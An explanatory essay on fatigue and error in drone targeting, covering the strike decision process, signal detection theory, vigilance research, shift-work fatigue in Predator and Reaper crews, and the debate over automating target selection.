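# Fatigue and error in drone targeting, and the case for automating the decision

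## How a drone strike is decided and what can go wrong

A drone strike is an attack by an uncrewed aircraft on a person, vehicle or building that somebody has judged to be a lawful target. That judgement is usually based on video, which operators may watch for hours from another continent, and on phone intercepts and other intelligence. "Operator" here means anyone who watches a remote sensor or takes part in the decision, including pilots, sensor operators and video analysts. Operators get tired and their attention drifts, and sometimes they mistake a civilian for a fighter or fail to see a civilian at all. Software that finds and classifies objects in images does not tire, and some people argue that it would make fewer such mistakes and should take over part or all of the decision. Others argue that the software is unreliable in war and that people supervise it badly. Whether automation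 would help depends largely on where in a strike the mistakes arise.

### From first sighting to assessment

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone of the US Air Force, illustrates how a strike is decided. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) says the crew normally works from the continental United States, far beyond radio line of sight of the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, the pilot both flies the aircraft and commands the mission. A sensor operator aims a turret that holds infrared and daylight cameras and a laser for measuring range and guiding weapons. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* also describes a mission intelligence coordinator, who passes information between the crew and the unit it supports, and a group of imagery analysts at another site, who watch the same live feed. An air operations centre tells the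 crew where to go and what to do.

Suppose a Reaper drone is circling over a road where insurgents have been burying bombs, and at dusk a man starts digging beside it. In their targeting manual, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide what happens next into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

*Find* means that someone notices him, perhaps the sensor operator or an analyst. He is then only an "emerging target", a detection that deserves a closer look. The staff may discard the detection, put it on the no-strike list, hand it to slower deliberate planning, or keep watching.

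To *fix* him, the sensor operator zooms in and the analysts compare the picture with other intelligence. They want his exact position and a positive identification, meaning a finding that he is what they suspect him to be. Clausen writes in an Air Force publicity article that the analysts can tell a woman with a child in her arms from a man with a gun, but gives no test results to support this. The argument over automation is about how difficult this kind of distinction is.

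The crew then *tracks* him. If they lose sight of him, they have to fix him again, and possibly find him again, because the man who comes out from behind a wall may be someone else.

Most of the checks take place in the step that the Joint Chiefs call *target*. Operations staff check the proposed strike against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted sites, often with a military lawyer's advice. They estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and clear the airspace. A commander or the commander's delegate approves or refuses the strike. If friendly troops are nearby, a controller on the ground coordinates the attack with the crew by radio. The Air Force revised its own targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records that the revision added requirements on limiting and responding to civilian harm.

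To *engage*, the pilot fires and the sensor operator holds the laser on the man until the missile arrives. The Joint Chiefs want identification to continue throughout the engagement, so a crew that sees something new should still stop. Afterwards the crew and analysts *assess* the strike by checking whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. This first assessment is about physical effect, so if the man was a farmer, the strike may still be recorded as a success unless somebody asks whether he was the right target.

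On paper this process is slow and involves many people, but it can also be quick. The Joint Chiefs note that when one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, finding and fixing can happen almost together, and the crew may get its approval through a much shorter procedure. The crew may also change during a mission. *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Reaper missions can last more than 20 hours, with crews working in three shifts of at most eight hours' flying. A crew may therefore inherit an identification that an earlier crew made.

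The usual strike in Ukraine is very different. It uses a first-person-view drone, a small, cheap aircraft that carries its own explosive. One soldier steers it into the target by watching the picture from its nose camera. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, puts the team for one strike at three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The list includes no separate room of image analysts and no staff to estimate collateral damage. The pilot has a single camera view, sent over a radio link that jamming may cut, and the possible target may have come into view only a minute ago. Measures that help a Reaper crew through a long, uneventful watch may do little for this pilot, whose problems are too little time and a poor picture.

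### Two kinds of error

If the man at the roadside is a farmer clearing a ditch and the crew reports him as a bomb-layer, the crew has made a false identification, which means mistaking someone for a lawful target. If he really is burying a bomb, the crew can still make a missed detection, which means failing to notice something that is there. For example, the commander approves the strike, the pilot fires, and a child on a bicycle rides into the corner of the picture, unseen because everyone is looking at the man's hands.

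Either error can kill a civilian, but they need different remedies. A second opinion on what the man is holding might save the farmer, but it would not help the child, who needs someone or something to watch the rest of the frame. An operator can also miss an enemy, and then the bomb stays in the road and the next convoy drives over it. The pressure on crews not to miss enemies is therefore legitimate, but it is also one reason false identifications are hard to eliminate.

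Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, quantifies this. It treats evidence as a matter of degree. A man burying a bomb usually looks more suspicious than a farmer, but not always, so plotting how suspicious each group looks gives two overlapping bell curves. The observer has to choose a threshold of suspicion and report everyone above it. The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-targets reported as targets.

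To compare the two, the theory converts each into a position on a standard bell curve, written z. For any proportion, z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve at which that proportion of its area lies to the left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Two quantities follow:

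d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is sensitivity, the distance between the observer's two bell curves in standard deviations. An observer who cannot tell farmers from bomb-layers at all has a d′ of zero. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a target. It is positive for a cautious observer and negative for one who reports targets readily.

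Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Say operators watch 1,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters.

| Observer | H | F | d′ | c | Fighters missed | Civilians reported as fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports readily | 0.977 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 | fewer than 1 | 495 |
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 | about 2 | about 158 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2 | +1 | 5 | about 23 |
| Neutral, with sharper discrimination | 0.933 | 0.067 | 3 | 0 | fewer than 1 | about 66 |

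The top three observers have the same d′, meaning they are equally good at telling the groups apart. They differ only in where they set the threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Only a higher d′ can reduce both kinds at once, as comparing the two neutral observers shows. The improvement might come from a better camera, a rested analyst, or software.

Where to draw the line is partly a commander's choice rather than a fact about eyesight. The Joint Chiefs write that a commander may accept more risk to civilians in order to respond faster when the target is an enemy's weapons of mass destruction. In the theory's terms, this means lowering c. The effect of fatigue is harder to classify. Detection of rare events tends to fall as a watch goes on, which is called the vigilance decrement. We need the false-alarm rate, F, as well as the hit rate to tell whether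 the observer has become worse at seeing or only less willing to report.

The table also shows how much the accuracy of reports depends on the base rate, the share of people under observation who really are targets. Even the sharper observer reports about 66 civilians along with 9 fighters, so about seven in eight reports are wrong. This is not the rate of wrongful strikes, because a strike follows many looks from several people, and each further look should rule out some of the civilians. How many it rules out depends on whether the later looks are independent, and an analyst who has already heard the word "bomb-layer" over the radio is not making an independent judgment.

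When the task is to spot bystanders, the child becomes the signal, and for safety the observer should report even the faintest hint of one. The same operator should therefore be slow to say "fighter" and quick to say "civilian", using the same camera and often within the same few seconds. A single "accuracy" figure for a person or a program does not show this difference.

Some errors originate in the data behind a strike, so even a fully attentive operator can watch the wrong building. The US strike that killed nearly 200 civilians at a school in Minab, Iran, appears to have resulted from faulty historical data, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

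### From highlighting to attacking

Software can enter the sequence at several points, with very different degrees of control over the decision. In the most limited role, target recognition software finds and classifies objects in sensor data. It draws a box round a truck or labels a shape as a person, and the operator decides what that means. A box on the screen might be enough to make the operator notice the child at the edge of the frame. CSIS describes this software as routine in Ukraine.

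A decision-support system goes further by combining data from many sources and recommending a target or an action, which a person accepts or rejects. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. According to RUSI, the tools on such a platform now help to identify and track people and objects, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards, with a different degree of automation for each task. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the reporter Katrina Manson, reports that much of the speed-up comes in the find and fix steps, before anyone authorises a strike. Manson worries that people's ability to cross-check is eroding in the process.

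Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how the two kinds of software can feed each other. The story is fiction, but Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, says armies already use the technology it describes. An algorithm flags unusual traffic at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and a program translates its owner's text message as containing the words "launching soon". Another program rates how likely he is to belong to the enemy force at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst on shift has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms. A drone then arrives overhead, and its recognition software labels four people loading crates as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The story is a critic's argument and gives no evidence of how often such a chain goes wrong, but it shows how a person can approve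 each step while exercising little judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the underlying tendency automation bias, which means relying on a system too much, either by following its wrong advice or by failing to act because it gave no alert.

The next step after recommending a target is attacking it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons classifies weapons by who selects the target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The official definition, which Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces, includes weapons that work this way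 but have a supervisor who can stop them. Academics tend to speak instead of a human "in the loop", whose consent the weapon needs, and a human "on the loop", who can only interrupt it.

For a tired operator the gap between "in" and "on" is wide. If the weapon waits for consent and the operator has stopped paying attention, nothing happens, and the cost is a missed target. If the weapon attacks unless stopped, the same lapse lets the strike go ahead. (An inattentive operator may of course also press "approve" out of habit, which removes most of the difference.)

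Technical capability alone does not determine whether a weapon selects its own targets. Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to strike. The Israeli Harpy was already finding and destroying radar transmitters without such a decision in the early 1990s. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected the targets.

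International forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS wants to widen the American definition to cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons, because it argues that the lethal decision is moving to such software. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a revised joint targeting manual, approved in April 2026 but unpublished, under which AI could start some steps of the targeting process that until now a person has had to start. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

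A retired Air Force general told Task & Purpose that the most important issue is whether humans will keep making the decision to strike or AI systems will gain that power. That choice leaves out most of the options, and the question is which degree of automation, if any, operator error justifies. Evidence that analysts overlook people late in a shift is a reason to have software highlight people, but not yet a reason to let it choose whom to kill. For that, software would have to tell farmers from people laying bombs better than the operators do, using the same poor images and doubtful intelligence.

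## Why detection declines during a long watch

The case for replacing operators with software because their attention fails depends on how soon it fails and what exactly gets worse. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem during the Second World War, when he saw that radar operators detected less the longer they watched. In his clock test, published in 1948, a person watched a pointer step round a dial and reported its rare double steps. Researchers now call every step an event, and each double step a signal or target.

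In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the 75 years of research that followed, Klein and Feltmate (2025) write that the decline was plain after the first half hour. A telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove it, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate also reproduce three early curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from near 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

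A telephone call provides little rest, so if one can restore detection, exhaustion is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the decline. Psychologists have argued ever since about what else causes it.

### Depleted, bored or more cautious

The best-known explanation is that watching is hard work. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) contrast this with the older view that such tasks take little effort and that people do badly because they are under-stimulated. As Wohleber et al. (2019) summarise the reasoning, keeping attention on a display takes a lot of mental effort, which uses up a limited supply of attentional resources, and detection falls as the supply runs down.

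People who have just finished a watch describe it as draining. Grier et al. (2003) cite reports of restlessness, sleepiness and headaches, and interpret them as consistent with a loss of capacity. *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004) reports that frustration rose steadily during a 40-minute watch. Warm's group also pointed to changes in blood flow in the brain. The self-reports are weaker evidence than the blood-flow changes, since a bored person would be restless and frustrated too.

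In the rival account, the decline starts with boredom. Too little happens to keep the operator engaged, a condition called underload, and the mind wanders. In one version, the operator has as much attention as before but less control over it as the watch goes on, so more of it goes to daydreams. In another, people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, and gradually come to favor the alternatives.

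Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the two accounts against each other in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. They had 595 students watch characters that flashed up for 40 milliseconds and press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. The task had five blocks, and everyone got a ten-second pause after each. About half the students also saw their accuracy for the block they had just done. Sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.17 per block among students who did not get this feedback, but by only 0.03 among those who did.

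Seeing a percentage on a screen does not give anyone rest, so Robison and colleagues argue that depletion could explain why feedback improves performance in general, but not why it nearly abolishes the decline. This is a good argument against depletion as the sole cause, at least in their task. But the task lasted nine minutes and one character in six was a target, conditions very different from a night spent watching a road. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, introduce other recent experiments in which the performance of more motivated or interested people declined less over time. They still conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline.

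The disagreement matters in practice because extra duties would make a bored operator more alert but might further exhaust a depleted one, who needs rest.

At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent suggested a third possibility. People late in a watch may distinguish signals from non-signals as well as ever but want more evidence before they report a signal. In signal detection theory, this would mean that the criterion (c) rises while sensitivity (d′) does not change.

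### Seeing less or reporting less

In a hypothetical watch, an operator starts by reporting 90% of the targets and 5% of the non-targets. An hour later the hit rate, H, has dropped to 80%. The explanation for this drop depends on the false-alarm rate, F, at that point.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| An hour later, fewer false alarms | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.90 | 0.61 |
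| An hour later, false alarms unchanged | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

For the first row, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which give the d′ and c shown. In the second row, the operator misses twice as many targets as before, but d′ has barely changed. Nearly all of the change is in c, which means the operator has become more cautious. In the third row, hits fall by the same amount but false alarms do not fall, and d′ drops to about 2.5, so this operator has become worse at telling targets from non-targets.

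A drone operator who has only grown more cautious will overlook more fighters and more bystanders, but will also be less likely to report a farmer as a bomb-layer. Falling sensitivity would increase missed detections, false reports or both, without reducing either.

Experiments since 1963 have disagreed about whether detection declines because observers become less sensitive to signals or because they apply a stricter criterion for reporting them. That year Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman partly reconciled the results by sorting the published experiments by type of task. Sensitivity fell only when events came 2.5 seconds or less apart and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, and even then it did not always fall.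 The criterion grew stricter in almost every kind of task. But in 1995 See and colleagues statistically reviewed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many slow and simple tasks.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses are an artefact of how they are calculated. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that most vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms, and a false-alarm rate that starts near zero cannot visibly fall.

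A very good observer who reports only 2 in 1,000 non-targets as targets will probably make no false alarms in either half of a watch if each half contains 100 non-targets. If she becomes more cautious in the second half, so that H falls from 0.90 to 0.80, her true false-alarm rate also falls, to less than 1 in 1,000, but 100 non-targets are too few to show this. Because z(0) has no finite value, researchers replace a zero with a small figure, often 0.01, so both calculations use the same F. With 0.01, the measured d′ drops from 3.6 to 3.2, although her real sensitivity has not changed.

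To show that this happens in practice, Thomson and his co-authors had people read a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. Most of the other words were everyday objects, which hardly anyone mistakes for an animal. For one group, they also included animals without four legs, as often as the targets, and these drew enough false alarms to measure. When they compared the targets only with these lookalikes, the criterion had become stricter and sensitivity had not fallen. When they combined all the non-targets, sensitivity again appeared to fall. Fraulini et al. (2017) disputed both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group overlooked a large part of the literature.

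A lapse is harder to fit into this scheme. An operator who is daydreaming or looking out of the window does not weigh the evidence at all. Hits and false alarms both fall while the lapse lasts, and the usual formulas may register a change in d′, c or both. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that two numbers, the hit and false-alarm rates, are too few to separate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses.

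Researchers can distinguish a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and lapses by varying the strength of the signal and plotting the share of "yes" answers against it, which normally gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they say yes. Lower sensitivity flattens the slope. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because even an obvious signal sometimes gets no response. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found all three changes. They concluded that sensitivity losses are possible after all.

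Later work with the same method has mostly found evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a large existing data set that appeared to show such a loss but gave evidence for lapses instead once researchers fitted such curves. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tested 356 people under conditions chosen to provoke a loss of sensitivity. Participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. Over time they grew more cautious and lapsed more often, but the statistical comparison gave decisive evidence against a fall in sensitivity. The team also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a fall, and traced that result to a badly specified model.

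Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, measured lapses more directly. They had people classify every image in a stream as shown for a short or a long time, so that they could see when someone failed to answer. These failures became more common as the task went on, but they did not account for the rise in the criterion, and d′ showed no reliable change.

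The experiment with the flashing zeros does not fit this pattern, because hits fell but false alarms did not. Caution alone therefore cannot explain the result, though lapses and careless key presses might. Most of the decline in most laboratory watches probably comes from a stricter criterion and moments of inattention, and a loss of sensitivity may add to it when events come fast and are hard to judge. An automated alert that makes the operator look again could help with both caution and inattention. Neither is a reason to think that the operator, once looking, has become worse at judging who is a fighter.

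### Why people miss rare targets

People may grow more cautious about reporting targets as a watch goes on because they learn how rare targets are. They tend to begin by expecting more targets than actually come, and they report at a rate to match. When few targets appear, they lower their reporting rate towards the true rate of targets. The psychologist Angus Craig's analysis of 30 published experiments, which Klein and Feltmate describe, strongly supported this explanation.

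Signal detection theory shows why it is a sensible thing to do, in a narrow sense. Let *p* be the share of events that are targets. An observer who wants as many correct answers as possible, and who minds both kinds of error equally, should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Give this observer a d′ of 2. If half of the events are targets, c is 0 and the observer catches 84% of them. With one target in ten, c rises to 1.1 and the catch drops to 46%. With one in a hundred, c is 2.3, and an observer doing exactly what the formula recommends will catch about 10% of the targets and miss the rest. Nearly all of the answers are still correct, because nearly all of them are "no".

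Real observers move in the same direction, though they do not do this calculation. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. A larger disc appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the condition. People made fewer hits and fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. They also grew more cautious as the session went on, especially when targets were rare, but d′ did not change.

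Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have studied the same problem in visual search, where the observer looks through one cluttered picture after another, as a baggage screener does. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They require more evidence before saying yes, and they give up sooner on each picture because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find. Giving up early may be the more serious problem for an analyst scanning a wide view of a village, because the analyst may stop before looking at everyone in it.

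If one error is worse than the other, the quantity in square brackets must be multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a target is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an observer who meets one target in a hundred should return to a neutral criterion of 0. A child about to enter the blast area is a target of this sort, rare and very harmful to miss. However, Mackworth's unsuccessful appeals to his observers suggest that telling operators this may not be enough.

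### Long watches in drone simulators

Clock hands and flashing letters are poor substitutes for a drone's video. *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest experiment to a real watch, conducted at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. The researchers put 22 soldiers, one of them a woman, in a simulator for the Army's Gray Eagle and Shadow drones, but the task ran on a tablet. The tablet showed a map with symbols for friendly and hostile units, and the soldiers pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared.

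Each soldier worked for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break between them. Some started with the slow part and others with the fast part. All had to sleep at least six hours the night before and avoid caffeine for 16 hours beforehand, so lost sleep, a separate problem for real crews, should have had little effect.

At the low rate, accuracy averaged about 92% in the first 15 minutes and 88% in the next 15, then stayed at roughly 80% until the end of the two hours. At the high rate, accuracy stayed near 91% throughout. For both rates combined, response time rose from about 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.28 seconds between minutes 30 and 45.

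The evidence that a busy operator stays alert is weak. Kelley and colleagues found nothing significant when they analysed accuracy at both rates together. The decline at the low rate appeared only when they analysed that condition by itself, and it barely reached the conventional threshold for significance. In the soldiers' second session, accuracy at the high rate also fell after the first 15 minutes.

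That second session tested two remedies. One group also steered the drone's camera to keep it on a chosen target. Another wore a visor that shone bright blue-green light for five minutes before the start and again in the break, and a control group got neither. Accuracy at the low rate seemed to change differently over time in each group, but no individual comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pandemic had cut recruitment short and technical faults had spoiled two people's data, which left two groups of five and one of ten. The experiment did not show that either remedy works, but the groups were too small to rule out a benefit.

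The soldiers were not drone operators, and their task had little in common with judging what a man is holding. Kelley and colleagues also report the percentage of correct responses rather than separate rates for hits and false alarms, so their figures don't show whether the soldiers noticed fewer events or reported fewer of those they noticed. Even 19 events a minute, about one every three seconds, is slower than the pace at which Parasuraman found losses of sensitivity. The result fits boredom or growing caution somewhat better than depletion, which ought to be worse in the busier condition.

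Wohleber et al. describe two earlier experiments on what the operator does after detecting something. Gunn and colleagues (2005) had people watch for threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of just over 32 minutes, and detection declined. In a follow-up, Parsons and colleagues (2007) let participants use the mouse to destroy the threat to their drone once they had detected it, and the decline disappeared.

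Acting on detections apparently kept participants engaged. This finding is awkward to apply to armed drones, because analysts should not destroy things to stay alert. Marking a position or moving the camera might work just as well, though the comparison with Gunn's experiment does not test that. Acting on a detection may also have given participants a form of feedback, which is known to help on its own.

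Missy Cummings and colleagues studied boredom in a simulated four-hour mission. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis from Cummings's laboratory at MIT, describes an experiment of this kind. One person supervised a team of uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner did much of the work so that the operator would be bored.

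The participants were distracted most of the time, and paid less attention to the screen with each hour. They also found things to do, and were busy for far more of the time than the mission required. Yet their performance did not necessarily suffer. They did better on some measures and worse on others than people in an earlier, busier version of the experiment. The best performers paid more attention than the rest, and coped with boredom either by concentrating intensely or by switching between tasks.

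Hart's result is a useful check on the laboratory work. Mind wandering may not lower an operator's score when an automated system does most of the job and the operator's part can wait a little. But it could be fatal when the important event lasts three seconds, as it may when a child rides into view.

### How much carries over to a real crew

A participant in a vigilance experiment typically sits alone, watches one display and has no stake in what appears on it, whereas members of a Reaper crew talk to each other, to analysts at another site and to the troops they support. Wohleber et al. note that sceptics have long cited such differences to question whether laboratory results apply to real work. People who monitor things for a living also often get breaks, which may reduce the decline. The psychologist Peter Hancock has blamed the decline on laboratory displays that bore people and leave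 them with no sense of control.

Some laboratory results support the sceptics. Mackworth's telephone call is one example. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Ordinary conversation among a drone crew could have much the same effect, as long as the whole crew does not look away from the picture at once. Switching between kinds of work may also help, because listening to the radio rests visual attention.

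Warm and his colleagues argued that better displays would not remove the problem, because automation keeps turning operators from controllers into monitors. Varying the work does not always prevent the decline either. Wohleber et al. gave participants several tasks to juggle in a two-hour drone simulation with imperfect automation, and accuracy on the harder surveillance task still fell. Some evidence also comes from industry, the source of about half of the thirty or so signal detection studies of vigilance that the psychologist John Swets reviewed in 1977. Across the whole set, the consistent effect of time was a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.

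Rotation should help with boredom and depletion because a fresh person takes over, but it may do less about caution. An analyst who hears at the start of a shift that nothing has moved for six hours has already learned that targets are rare, and could start with the strict criterion that the previous analyst took hours to adopt. Shift changes also come too late to prevent the decline. At the low event rate, the simulator soldiers' accuracy had stopped falling after about half an hour, while Kelley and colleagues say that drone operators often work eight-hour shifts.

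Feedback is the most reliable remedy in the laboratory, but it is scarce in a real watch because nobody can tell an analyst about people everyone missed. Training can supply some of it in advance. Robison and colleagues cite an experiment in which soldiers practised finding improvised explosive devices. Those who received feedback while training did better on a later test without feedback, although their detection still declined during the test.

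Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have established when performance starts to fall in actual operations. They add that real events come irregularly and often less frequently than in their experiment. A crew watching an empty road at night may wait an hour for an event, and a test with four events a minute cannot show how well they would notice it.

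## Shift work, sleep loss and burnout in drone crews

The soldiers in the Army's drone simulator had slept for at least six hours before their test, and most laboratory vigilance tests last two hours or less. But a drone operator on a night shift may work from 10:30 p.m. to 7 a.m. after several days of broken sleep. Losing sleep and working against the body clock cause a kind of fatigue that a telephone call or a score on the screen will not cure.

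### How a night shift lowers alertness

Alertness depends mainly on how long people have been awake, how much sleep they have missed over the past few days, and the time on their body clock, the internal rhythm that makes even rested people sleepy at night. The SAFTE model (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), which Steven Hursh and colleagues described in 2004, combines all three. It represents sleep as a reservoir that drains while a person is awake and refills during sleep:

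E = 100 × R/Rmax + C + I

E, or effectiveness, is roughly the speed at which someone does simple mental tests, as a percentage of the same person's speed when rested. R is the level of the reservoir. A full one (Rmax) holds 2,880 units, and a waking person uses half a unit a minute, so it would run dry after four days. I is a small, temporary penalty for grogginess after waking. C is the effect of the body clock, in percentage points:

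C = [7 + 5 × (1 − R/Rmax)] × c

Here c rises and falls over the day, from about +1.3 at 8 p.m. to −1.3 at 4 a.m. The term in square brackets grows as the reservoir drains, so the early morning hours are harder on someone who is short of sleep.

Suppose an operator wakes at 8 a.m. with a full reservoir before her first night shift. By 8 p.m. she has used 360 units, which leaves the reservoir 87.5% full. The body clock adds about 10 points, so E is about 97%. By 4 a.m. the reservoir is down to 79%, the body clock subtracts 10 points, and E is about 69%. The extra eight hours awake account for less than a third of the fall in E, and the time of night accounts for the rest.

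The following nights may be worse. She goes to bed in the morning, when the body clock works against sleep, so she probably sleeps less and starts the next shift with a lower reservoir, a shortfall called sleep debt. E predicts how an average person performs on simple tests, not on a complex task like telling a farmer from a bomb-layer.

### Gathering evidence more slowly

A diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, gives one account of what fatigue might do to such a judgement. An operator is deciding whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel. Each glimpse adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. The total starts at zero, and the operator says "rifle" when it reaches +a and "shovel" when it reaches −a. On average the total moves towards the right answer at a rate v, called the drift, with random noise of size s. Then

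share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. In this model, a tired operator has a lower drift. The numbers below are invented, with s set to 1.

| Operator | Drift, v | Evidence required, a | Correct | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1.0 | 1.0 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Tired, same standard of evidence | 0.7 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.86 seconds |
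| Tired, higher standard of evidence | 0.7 | 1.43 | 88% | 1.55 seconds |

A tired operator can be as accurate as a rested one but needs about twice as long. The delay may be harmless when a Reaper has been circling for hours, but it is dangerous when the man being watched is about to walk indoors or when the operator is steering a first-person-view drone at him.

If the operator gets only a fixed viewing time T, sensitivity in this model is

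d′ = 2v√T / s

so a drift 30% lower means a d′ 30% lower. In the earlier example of 1,000 people under observation, the neutral observer with a d′ of 2 reported about 158 civilians as fighters. With a d′ of 1.4 the number would be about 240, and the observer would also miss slightly more fighters. This would be a real loss of the ability to tell people apart, whereas most of the decline in laboratory watches seems to come from caution and inattention. Whether tired drone crews lose drift in this way is a separate matter, which needs tests of crews.

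### Tests and surveys of Predator and Reaper crews

Anthony Tvaryanas led the most useful field study, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in April and May 2005. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) describes tests of 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and 3 intelligence staff who flew the Predator, a smaller predecessor of the Reaper, over Iraq and Afghanistan. Shifts lasted eight and a half hours. Participants took the tests shortly before and after a real shift, so the study measured performance as well as how people said they felt.

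In the main test, participants watched a small screen for ten minutes and pressed a button whenever a counter started running. After a shift their reactions were 10.9% slower on average, and the slowing was greatest on night shifts. The slowest tenth of responses lengthened by 17.8% and the fastest tenth by 7.1%. Responses longer than half a second, which researchers count as lapses, did not become significantly more common. Thompson and colleagues attribute the differences in performance to lapses, but they found only that people ended evening shifts with fewer lapses than day or night shifts. Even the fastest responses slowed, which looks more like a general loss of speed.

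The other tests gave milder or less clear results. Correct answers per minute in mental arithmetic fell by 5.1%, with no significant change in accuracy. In a flight simulator, the pilots' airspeed errors nearly tripled after a shift, but their control of altitude improved, perhaps through practice.

Thompson and colleagues also ran the crews' sleep logs through software based on SAFTE. The odds that predicted effectiveness would fall below 75% were about 12 times as high on the night shift as on the day shift. The sample was so small that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 139.

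Surprisingly, the crews averaged just over seven hours of sleep a day, according to both their logs and their wrist monitors. Thompson and colleagues argue that much of this sleep was poor, and reduce the figure to between 4.4 and 5.6 hours by counting a poor night as a third of its length and a moderate one as two thirds, but these weights are arbitrary. The questionnaires give better evidence of a problem, as 54% of participants met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, meaning insomnia or excessive sleepiness caused by working hours. The figure was 7% among crews of AWACS radar aircraft, who also have a heavy workload and frequent deployments.

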